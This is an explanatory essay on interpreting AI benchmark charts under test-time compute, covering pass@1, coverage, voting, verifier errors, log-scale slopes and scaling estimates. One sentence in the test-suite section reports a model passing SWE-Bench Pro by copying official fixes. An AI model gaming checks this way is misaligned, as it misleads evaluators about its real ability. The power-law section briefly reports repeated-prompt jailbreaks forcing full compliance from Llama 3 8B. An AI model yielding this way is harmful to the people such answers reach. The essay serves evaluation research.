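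Training can raise one measure of accuracy while lowering another. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training a small model to imitate a stronger one raised its pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 7.8 percentage points but lowered its coverage at 1,024 attempts by 16.7 points.

### Different measures on one chart

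OpenAI's bar charts for o1 show pass@1 as a solid bar and the majority vote over 64 attempts as a shaded region. The caption explains the shading, and an appendix lists both scores for o1 and the older GPT-4o on AIME 2024. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with single attempts and 13.4% with majority voting, far below o1's 74% and 83%. Either comparison is fair because both models are scored the same way.

The gain from voting, shown by the shaded region, varies and can be negative. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, voting raised the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, from 65.9% to 73.7%, but lowered o1's own score from 69.2% to 68.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. The text of the post is also less clear than the appendix. In the text, OpenAI writes that GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME 2024 problems on average, which matches neither its pass@1 score nor its majority-vote score.

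The same post shows how much a score can depend on the rules for choosing among attempts. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many candidate programs for each problem. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average, but the system scored 213 by using tests and a scoring model to choose which to submit. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold. That last score is close to coverage, because the contest's grader identified the correct programs.

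In February 2025, a chart of this kind caused a public dispute. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's new model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", then gave scores on other benchmarks without naming the measure. Its charts also had shaded regions. Interconnects' newsletter article *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published at the launch, asked what those regions showed and noted that, without this detail, readers couldn't know the cost of running each model.

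Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of having incentives "to cheat and deceive in evals", according to posts collected by the news site LatestLY. Power also wrote that "o3-mini is better in every eval compared to grok 3", referring to a small OpenAI reasoning model. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used."

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports the disputed AIME 2025 scores. With single attempts, o3-mini at high effort scored 86.6%, Grok 3 mini 82% and Grok 3 77.3%. Grok 3 therefore beat o3-mini only when its score from a vote over 64 attempts was compared with o3-mini's single-attempt score. The vote raised Grok 3's score by 16 points and required about 64 times as much computation.

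Both sides were partly right. Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had drawn shaded bars for votes over 64 attempts, but the o1 post compared OpenAI's own models and gave both measures for each on AIME. Power was right about AIME 2025, but the claim about "every eval" was too broad if it covered the smaller Grok model. The newsletter article *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In *Grok Grok*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the light blue part of the bars an unfair comparison with other models, but not a lie.

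### When the label is missing

Readers can often identify an unlabeled measure from the curve's behavior. The table lists the usual names for each measure and how its curve changes as the number of attempts grows while their typical length stays the same.

| Measure | Other labels | With more attempts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | avg@k, mean accuracy | stays the same | none from sampling |
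| Coverage | pass@k, any correct, oracle | rises, never falls | share of questions the model can ever get right |
| Majority vote | maj@k, cons@k, self-consistency | soon flattens, may dip | share of questions whose most common answer is right |
| Best-of-k | best-of-N, re-ranked | rises, flattens or falls | coverage |

If the horizontal axis counts attempts and the curve rises steadily, the vertical axis can't be pass@1. If the curve is still climbing after a thousand attempts, it is probably coverage, or best-of-k with a very reliable verifier, since accuracy under voting normally flattens much earlier. If the curve clearly falls, it can't be coverage calculated from a single pool of attempts.

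The step from one attempt to two is especially informative. When two attempts disagree, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random gives the same expected score as a single attempt. Coverage, however, rises immediately, from 27% to 41% in the three-question example. A visible jump at two attempts therefore suggests that the plot shows coverage or accuracy with a verifier.

The type of task also narrows the possibilities. A vote needs short answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical, so a score from many attempts at programming or proof problems is more likely to be coverage or best-of-k.

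On a small benchmark, the exact percentage can help identify which accuracy is plotted. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so Grok 3's 93.3% is 28 correct answers. Its 77.3% would be 23.2, so it must be an average over repeated attempts. A whole number is weaker evidence because it could come from either one vote or one attempt per question. A fraction doesn't prove that a score is pass@1 either. OpenAI reported 13.9 out of 15 for o1 after re-ranking 1,000 attempts, presumably because it averaged over several repetitions.

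Even with a "pass@1" label, it is worth checking what counts as success within an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, count an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers is right. Their average is a pass@1 score by definition, but it behaves partly like coverage, because a longer attempt has room for more submissions.

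## Checking whether right answers can be picked out

A coverage curve shows what a user would receive only if something can pick out the correct answer from the model's *k* attempts. The answer key does this during an evaluation, but a user with a new question doesn't have one. If a model answers a tax question 100 times and is right once, the question counts as solved in the coverage score, but the user has 100 answers and no way to tell which one is correct.

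The user needs a verifier that can recognise a right answer without knowing the solution beforehand. Bay and Yearick argue that few domains have a reliable one. In other domains, a system has to pick the most common answer or rely on a learned score.

### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in soundness, which means how reliably they reject wrong answers. The table lists the common kinds, roughly from most to least sound.

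| Verifier | What acceptance shows | Available to a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid for the statement as formally written | Yes, if the problem has a formal statement |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the known one | No |
| Test suite | The program works on the cases tested | Often, for software |
| Scoring model | Another model rates the answer highly | Yes |
| The model's own judgement | The model that wrote the answer also favours it | Yes |

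*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) sorts 20 earlier papers by the verifier they used. Eight used an "oracle", a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. In all eight, the oracle was a proof checker, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

An answer key reliably checks the final answer but not the steps that led to it. It belongs only in evaluations, and an evaluator who tells the model mid-run whether its answer is right is giving it information from the key.

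A wrong program can pass a test suite that doesn't cover the cases where it fails. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tests also can't show where a program came from, so a model passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the official fixes.

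Models that score answers often make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models that judged answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these figures to 96% and 53%, so the extra judging barely helped. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

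On GPQA's science questions, however, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the accuracy of the delivered answer by 4.8 percentage points when the system chose from 64 attempts. Another verifier, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, did better than the judges in mathematics but worse than a single judge on GPQA. The ranking in the table is therefore only a rough guide, and a verifier's error rates must be measured on the kind of question used in the plot.

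A model's own judgement adds the least independent information, because the misconception behind a wrong answer can also lead the model to approve it.

### How false acceptances limit accuracy

Suppose a system generates attempts at a question one by one and returns the first that the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *f* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and assume that it accepts every right one. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

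- It is right and the verifier accepts it, with chance *p*.
- It is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with chance (1 − *p*)*f*.
- The verifier rejects it, and the system tries again with the same chances as before.

Rejections only delay the result. The chance that the first accepted answer is right is therefore the share of acceptances that are right:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.05, this is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. The verifier rejects 95% of wrong answers, but the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, so about five wrong answers get through for each right one. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts can't raise the result above 17%.

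If the system gives up after *N* attempts, it may also return nothing. Iyengar's formula for this case, with *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* as the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, is

(*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

For the same question and verifier, it gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Right answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
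| 1,000 | 100% | 17% |

The verifier looks almost perfect at ten attempts, but at a thousand, coverage is about six times the accuracy that the user gets. A trial with a few attempts per question therefore doesn't show that accuracy with a verifier will keep rising with coverage over many more attempts.

The first accepted answer is least reliable on hard questions. With *f* still at 0.05, it is right 95% of the time if *p* is 0.5, 69% if *p* is 0.1, and only 2% if *p* is 0.001. Yet hard questions keep a coverage curve rising at large *k*. For the first accepted answer to be right 90% of the time when *p* is 0.01, a verifier would have to accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

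Real verifiers also reject some right answers. This matters little when the system can try again many times, but it can substantially lower the solve rate when the system has only one attempt. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, an agent solved 32.5% of tasks in one attempt. When a language-model verifier filtered those attempts, the figure fell to 25.1%.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates the verifier's effect by corrupting its verdicts on grade-school mathematics problems. The small model was right 20.9% of the time in a single attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect verifier, it scored 77.2%, the same as its coverage. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random cut the score to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. A majority vote over the same attempts, which uses no verifier, scored 45.5%, so it did better than a verifier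 that was right 70% of the time.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each has an extended version with many more tests. The team used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then estimated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited attempts.

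Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts would leave accuracy below what GPT-4o achieved with one. This is the basis for the claim that resampling can't make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. Further attempts produce more accepted answers, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The weak model therefore can't catch up if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's single answer.

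Iyengar's results on HumanEval seem to contradict this. The original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Iyengar presents the result as a replication, but the two studies measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measure what share of accepted programs are wrong, while Iyengar measures what share of wrong programs the tests accept. A strong model can have a higher rate on Iyengar's measure and a lower one on Stroebl's because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. With Iyengar's two acceptance rates, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would be right, against 88% of the weak model's.

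Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for an incorrect one that passed the tests. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough deduction it was zero.

Their simplified model shows why the best number of attempts is so low. In the version fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard tasks 13% of the time, and the tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. Among tasks whose first two programs were rejected, only 3% are easy. A third attempt at these tasks has a 15% chance of producing an accepted right program and a 21% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right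 one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

These curves bend downward because of the deduction. Without it, the same figures imply that accuracy rises from 56% with one attempt to a ceiling of about 72%, while coverage approaches 100%. Extra attempts would still raise accuracy, but by much less than they raise coverage.

The study covers only short Python functions, models from 2024 or earlier, and tests written by people, so its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Most of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests, so a better test suite would raise the maximum accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues also offer no evidence on how much harm a wrong program does, which determines when to stop sampling. Their results show that a weak model can't overcome a particular flawed verifier with more compute, but they don't establish a limit on what the model could do with a better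 verifier.

### How much coverage reaches the user

More recent measurements show large gaps outside programming too. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time, and coverage at 16 attempts was 68.9%. Majority voting picked the right answer for 33.6% of problems, and voting weighted by a trained verifier's scores picked it for 38.0%.

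The gap widened as the number of attempts grew. Between 8 and 16 attempts, coverage rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the weighted vote improved by only 0.1 points. Many of the newly covered problems had just one or two right answers among the 16, and the system rarely chose them. The weighted vote returned the right answer 4.9% of the time when it appeared once, compared with 75.6% when it appeared at least three times. Returning the attempt with the highest verifier score found more of the rare answers, including 14.8% of those that appeared once, but did slightly worse overall.

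The coverage figure may also overstate how well the model reasons. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine 195 derivations that ended in the right number, without telling it which answers were right. It judged only 12 to be supported by the information given. People rechecked 20 of the verdicts and agreed with all of them. Yue and Qu chose one derivation per problem, so 12 in 195 isn't an estimate of the rate across all the model's right answers. About 12% of the rejections also involved facts about the diagram that the written description left open. Still, a user who wanted valid derivations would have received far fewer than the coverage curve suggests.

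A better verifier can close most of the gap on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. When the 32 attempts at a puzzle included both right and wrong answers, a majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time. A trained verifier cut that rate to 3.1%. Yue and Qu tried larger verifiers, groups of verifiers and different training methods on geometry, but none closed the gap consistently.

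When a best-of-k curve beats the majority vote, the verifier may be answering the questions itself rather than recognising good attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these explanations for five verifiers on questions about videos. Some of the gains came from selection. For example, on one benchmark, a verifier built on a different model added 7.94 percentage points over the vote. But if a plot pairs a small model with a much stronger verifier, a reader needs to know the verifier's own score before crediting the small model with the gain.

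### When a proof checker does the picking

In formal mathematics, coverage is the share of problems for which the user gets a valid proof, because a proof checker can test every attempt. If one attempt in a thousand passes, the user can keep that proof and ignore the other 999. A coverage curve that keeps rising at high *k* is therefore direct evidence of what the model can prove with that much compute.

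Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collection, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247. The other four resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran GPT-6 Astra again, with larger budgets and varied settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, it resolved five conjectures. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. Those two count in full because the checker could identify the successful attempt without an answer key. The total of five isn't a point on an ordinary coverage curve, since the number of attempts and the budgets varied.

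Without a proof checker, people have to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier Google DeepMind effort in which graders marked 200 candidate AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 13 (6.5%) meaningfully correct.

For problems with known solutions, machine-checked proofs can be very cheap. *Eureka* (2026) reports that a system built on an open-weight model proved at least 99% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from a university mathematics competition. Token charges came to $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. In this case, a plot of coverage against cost shows what a user would receive and pay for.

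Even so, a proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues found several such errors in a public collection of conjectures (*h1*, 2026). The collection's formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have proved, lacked a condition, so their system produced a short disproof of it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a different statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

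Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the statement in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which requires the submitted theorem to match a trusted version exactly, rejects added assumptions and rechecks the whole proof. Mathematicians took similar care in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version that people could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day, after checking that the formal statement matched the usual one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that the code didn't exploit a bug in Lean's core.

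Requiring formal proofs can also make a model look weaker than it is. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard results that Lean's library lacks. A low curve may then reflect the difficulty of formalization as well as of the mathematics.

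## Reading a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis

The dots on a log-x plot often lie close to a straight line, and its slope shows how fast the score rises as compute multiplies. The equation of the line is

score = *a* + *b* × log10(*C*),

where *C* is the compute per question, *a* is the score at one unit of compute, and *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. A doubling adds about 0.3*b* points wherever it starts, because log10(2) is about 0.3.

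Customers pay for units of compute, though, and not for multiples. The gain from one further unit is the derivative of the score with respect to *C*,

*b* / (2.3 × *C*),

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. A system that already uses ten times as much compute therefore gets a tenth as much from each extra unit.

### What each further step costs

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the test-time panel of OpenAI's o1 chart as a rise from about 20% to about 80% on AIME. The compute axis has no numbers, but Ord judges that it spans almost exactly a factor of 100, which makes *b* 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different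 slope, often a shallower one.

Suppose the leftmost dot costs $1 a question. The price is invented, but the ratios follow from the line.

| Cost per question | Score | Extra cost of the last 30 points | Cost of each of those points | Gain from one more dollar, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | – | – | 13 points |
| $10 | 50% | $9 | $0.30 | 1.3 points |
| $100 | 80% | $90 | $3.00 | 0.13 points |

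On a linear axis from $0 to $100, this curve would reach 50% a tenth of the way across and climb the last 30 points over the remaining nine tenths. On the log-x plot, both halves of the climb have the same width.

The line also can't continue forever, because it would reach 100% at about $464 a question and 110% at $1,000. The real curve has to flatten by the time it reaches 100%.

### Ord's case against the straight line

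In a January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that many people were misreading these plots. Most logarithmic charts have the logarithm on the vertical axis. The usual chart of Moore's law, for example, shows the number of transistors on a chip rising in a straight line over the years, which makes exponential growth look steady. When the logarithm is on the horizontal axis, a straight line instead makes slowing gains look steady. Ord prefers to say that compute, and with it money and energy, has to grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a constant rate.

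Ord calls exponential growth in compute "the characteristic signature of brute force", meaning the simplest approach, repeated. Computer scientists often treat it as a sign that a problem, or the current approach to it, is intractable. The shape alone doesn't show whether o1 works by brute force, because refined methods can also need exponentially more compute, and the repeated-sampling curves in *Large Language Monkeys* look fairly straight too between about 20% and 80%.

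The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but whether the returns are disappointing depends on how much a percentage point is worth. How much the resemblance to repeated sampling matters depends on what produces the straight line.

### Why repeated sampling looks straight

If a model gets a question right with chance *p* per attempt, the question's coverage after *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is small, coverage is about 10% at *k* = 0.1/*p*, 63% at *k* = 1/*p*, and 95% at *k* = 3/*p*. On a logarithmic axis, the question therefore goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved in a fairly narrow band around *k* = 1/*p*. A question with *p* = 1/100 tends to be solved at around 100 attempts, and one with *p* = 1/10,000 at around 10,000.

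A long straight line needs questions of very different difficulty. If every question had the same *p*, they would all go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved over the same range of attempts. With *p* = 1/100, for example, coverage would go from 10% at 10 attempts to 63% at 100 and practically 100% at 1,000. In the simplest case, the difficulties are spread evenly on a log scale, so that as many questions have a *p* between 1/10 and 1/100 as between 1/100 and 1/1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then reaches a new band of questions of the same size, so coverage rises by equal steps.

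The table shows this calculation for two imaginary benchmarks. In both, *p* varies by a factor of 10,000, but every question in the second is 100 times harder.

| Attempts | *p* from 1 down to 1/10,000 | *p* from 1/100 down to 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 32% | 1% |
| 100 | 56% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 98% |

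In the middle of each column, coverage rises by 22 to 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The ten-thousandfold range of difficulty contains four tenfold bands, so each band holds a quarter of the questions. The calculation involves no reasoning and no improvement from one attempt to the next. The slope comes from how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty for this model.

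A similar explanation applies when an evaluator produces the curve by scoring one long run. The curve rises whenever another attempt reaches its final score. If it is straight on a log-x plot, about as many attempts reach their final score between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens as between 100,000 and a million. This shows how long the successes took, but not whether the model succeeded by working carefully or by trying one thing after another.

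### The power-law version

Real benchmarks don't have perfectly even difficulties. For several models, a good fit to the coverage curve is

coverage = exp(−*A* × *k*^−*β*),

where *A* and *β* are constants for one model on one benchmark. This is a power law, because the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the fit is odd. On any single question, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

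Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law to the hardest questions. The chance that a question remains unsolved falls exponentially once the number of attempts *k* is near 1/*p*, where *p* is the question's success rate per attempt. But a few questions have such a small *p* that they are still unsolved after thousands of attempts, which slows the average improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *β* appears if the density of questions near *p* = 0 follows *p*^(*β* − 1) and, under mild assumptions, only if it does.

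For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 128 MATH problems, their fit has *A* = 4.113 and *β* = 0.370. The formula then gives coverage of 1.6% with one attempt, 17% with 10, 47% with 100, 73% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000. Successive tenfold increases in attempts add 16, 30, 25 and 15 percentage points. The stretch from 10 to 1,000 attempts, seen alone, would look like a straight line.

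With *β* = 0.370, each tenfold band of very hard questions contains about 43% as many questions as the band before it. If *β* were zero, the questions would be spread evenly across the bands. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a benchmark with even bands and a hardest question doesn't ultimately follow a power law. Once *k* is well past 1/*p* for the hardest question, the remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially.

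At its steepest, the Pythia-12B curve climbs 31 points for each tenfold increase on the horizontal axis. Ord's reading of the o1 panel gives 30. These slopes can't be used to compare the models' ability, because the benchmarks differ and one axis counts attempts. But Pythia-12B, a weak model with no training in reasoning, produces about the same slope through repeated sampling, so a slope of 30 points is not evidence of a sophisticated method.

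The pattern isn't universal. The same mathematics applies to jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many prompts to get a harmful answer out of a model. Attackers got Llama 3 8B Instruct to comply with every request within the permitted number of attempts. With no very hard cases to slow the average, their success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws turn up so often elsewhere because designers deliberately give benchmarks a spread of difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns.

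### The bends near 0% and 100%

The second benchmark in the table above produces a full S-shaped curve. Coverage barely rises until *k* approaches 1/*p* for the easiest questions, then climbs steadily, then flattens as the last of the hardest questions are solved. The first benchmark shows only the upper part of the S because its easiest questions are solved on the first attempt. Most published plots show only part of such a curve, and most of the gain happens in the straight middle section.

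A slope therefore describes only the range of scores it was measured over. With ten times the compute, one model may gain 8 points from a starting score of 1% and another 24 points from 56%, even though their curves have the same shape. Gains may shrink above 80% only because few unsolved questions are left. Similarly, an upward turn near the bottom of a curve does not by itself show that the model has begun to use its compute better.

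Extending the line to the right is risky for a separate reason. Ord points out in an online comment that the usual curves stop before they reach the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol). Beyond that, the system has to replace its earlier work with a summary. Ord guesses that the line would kink there and continue at a slightly lower slope, but nobody can check this against a curve that ends at 100,000 tokens.

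### Are the returns really diminishing?

The horizontal axis of these plots has real units, such as tokens, at least when the publisher prints them. The vertical axis is more doubtful. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects to reading speed-ups and slow-downs into plots of benchmark scores over time, and the objection applies just as well to plots of scores against compute. Most benchmarks are collections of tasks, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so ten points near the bottom may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points near the top.

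Lizka gives the example of FrontierMath, whose main set has 300 problems. A 20-point gain means 60 more solved problems, but the score doesn't show whether the model improved broadly at mathematics or learned one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. Lizka is more comfortable with measures that have their own units, such as an agent's profits or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can usually complete.

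The first imaginary benchmark shows how much the choice of questions matters. If its designer had left out the harder half of the questions, those with *p* below 1/100, the same model would score 21% with one attempt, 61% with 10 and 95% with 100. The first tenfold increase in attempts would add 40 points instead of 21.

This weakens Ord's use of the word "disappointing" and, equally, any claim that a straight line shows steady progress in ability. It doesn't affect the compute calculation, which concerns only the benchmark. The second 30 points still took ten times as much compute as the first.

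A different vertical scale can even change which step looks larger. METR notes that the last five points before perfect reliability can be worth far more than five points in the middle of the range, and describes a scale that reflects this, the "number of nines of reliability":

nines = −log10(1 − success rate).

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. On this scale, the o1 line goes from 0.10 nines at 20% to 0.30 at 50% and 0.70 at 80%. The second tenfold increase in compute adds twice as many nines as the first, so the straight line becomes a curve that bends upward. The second step also costs ten times as much, so returns per dollar still fall, but by a factor of five instead of ten.

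For repeated attempts at a single question, returns measured in nines don't diminish. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten and a perfect verifier checks the results, about every 22 attempts add another nine to the chance of success. Whether nines are the right unit depends on the job. Someone who runs an unattended payment system may care about little else, while a mathematician looking for one proof would be happy with a 20% chance.

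### When a steep price is worth paying

The score also doesn't measure what a right answer is worth. Suppose a right answer is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing. On the o1 line with the invented prices, the average gain per question after costs is $19 at the $1 setting and $40 at the $10 setting, but the $100 setting loses an average of $20. If a right answer is worth $1,000 instead, the average gains are $199, $490 and $700, so the most expensive setting is the best of the three. As long as the line stays straight, the best amount to spend per question is about 13% of the value of a right answer, because at that point the value of the marginal gain equals its cost.

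METR expresses the same trade-off as a single number, the expenditure-adjusted score. This is the score that, if it were free, would be worth as much to the user as running the model at its best level of spending. From the same plot, the customer with $100 at stake gets an adjusted score of about 40%, and the one with $1,000 at stake gets about 70% if the $100 setting is the highest available.

A result can also have most of its value only when it is complete. Half a proof of an open conjecture may be worth little, so a cheaper setting that never finishes the proof is no use to a mathematician who needs all of it. Whether the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved were worth their price doesn't depend on how many points per dollar the model was gaining at the time. Prices for a given level of performance also fall from year to year, so a setting that isn't worth its cost now may be worth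 it later.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West, who worked on METR's time horizons, raised a broader form of this reply, asking whether the value of AI models might be growing exponentially along with their costs. He pointed to a post in which OpenAI graphs its compute and its revenue, both roughly tripling each year. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that more compute had caused the revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue had paid for the compute. West also asked for evidence of how a model's value changes with its capabilities, and Ord gave reasons for doubt but no measurement. Ord did concede that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the problem much, because the problem is the rising cost.

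### Comparing two slopes: the 10,000-fold estimate

Ord draws a much stronger conclusion from the o1 chart by comparing its two panels. In Ord's reading, both panels span a factor of 100 in compute, but the score rises from 20% to 80% in the test-time panel and only from about 33% to about 66% in the training panel, which covers reinforcement learning. The training line is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in test-time compute but would take four in reinforcement learning compute, a factor of 10,000.

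If the test-time line is *r* times as steep as the training line, multiplying test-time compute by *M* has the same effect as multiplying training compute by *M*^*r*. With *r* = 2, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute matches a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, and a threefold increase matches a ninefold one.

Because *r* is an exponent, small errors in reading the dots on an unnumbered chart become large errors in the result. Ord's own figures of 33% and 66% give 16.5 points per tenfold, slightly more than half of 30. At that slope, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more training compute. If the true rise were from 30% to 70%, it would take 1,000 times more, and if it were from 36% to 63%, about 28,000 times more.

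Ord offers two checks, and the better one is OpenAI's later chart for o3. Over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. That is about 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, close to the first reading. However, both charts cover one company's models on one kind of mathematics problem.

The other check compares how much reasoning models need to reach the same scores. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so by Ord's rule it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it roughly does. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord observes that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that figure is a guess, so the agreement can't confirm the rule. A better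 base model or better training data could also have saved tokens in both cases.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that adding test-time compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough of that compute. It also agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. But it questions the number because the axis values are missing, there are few data points, and outsiders don't know details that often affect such slopes.

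Epoch AI also notes that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show what OpenAI could have achieved, but it does show that the estimate of *r* is sensitive to the choice of algorithm. If a better algorithm doubled the slope of the training line in the o1 chart, *r* would fall from 2 to 1, and matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would take 100 times as much training compute instead of 10,000 times. OpenAI also had little reason to economise at the time, since reinforcement learning was still a small part of its training bill.

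No single exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute holds for every task, either. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models do things that earlier versions couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute. On those tasks, the earlier model's line is flat, and more test-time compute can't replace the training.

In OpenAI's early reasoning models, AIME scores rose more slowly per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute than per tenfold increase in test-time compute. The charts show this even without numbers. The evidence does not support the broader claim in the abstract of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an academic version of the argument, which gives the 10,000-fold figure as what language models typically need. The size of the factor is uncertain by at least tenfold, and there is no good reason to apply it to models that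 other companies trained later with other algorithms.

Ord nevertheless builds on it. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in the older kind of training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. With *r* = 2, Ord infers that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the same boost. It would have to grow about 250,000-fold with *r* = 1.8 and 1,000-fold with *r* = 1.

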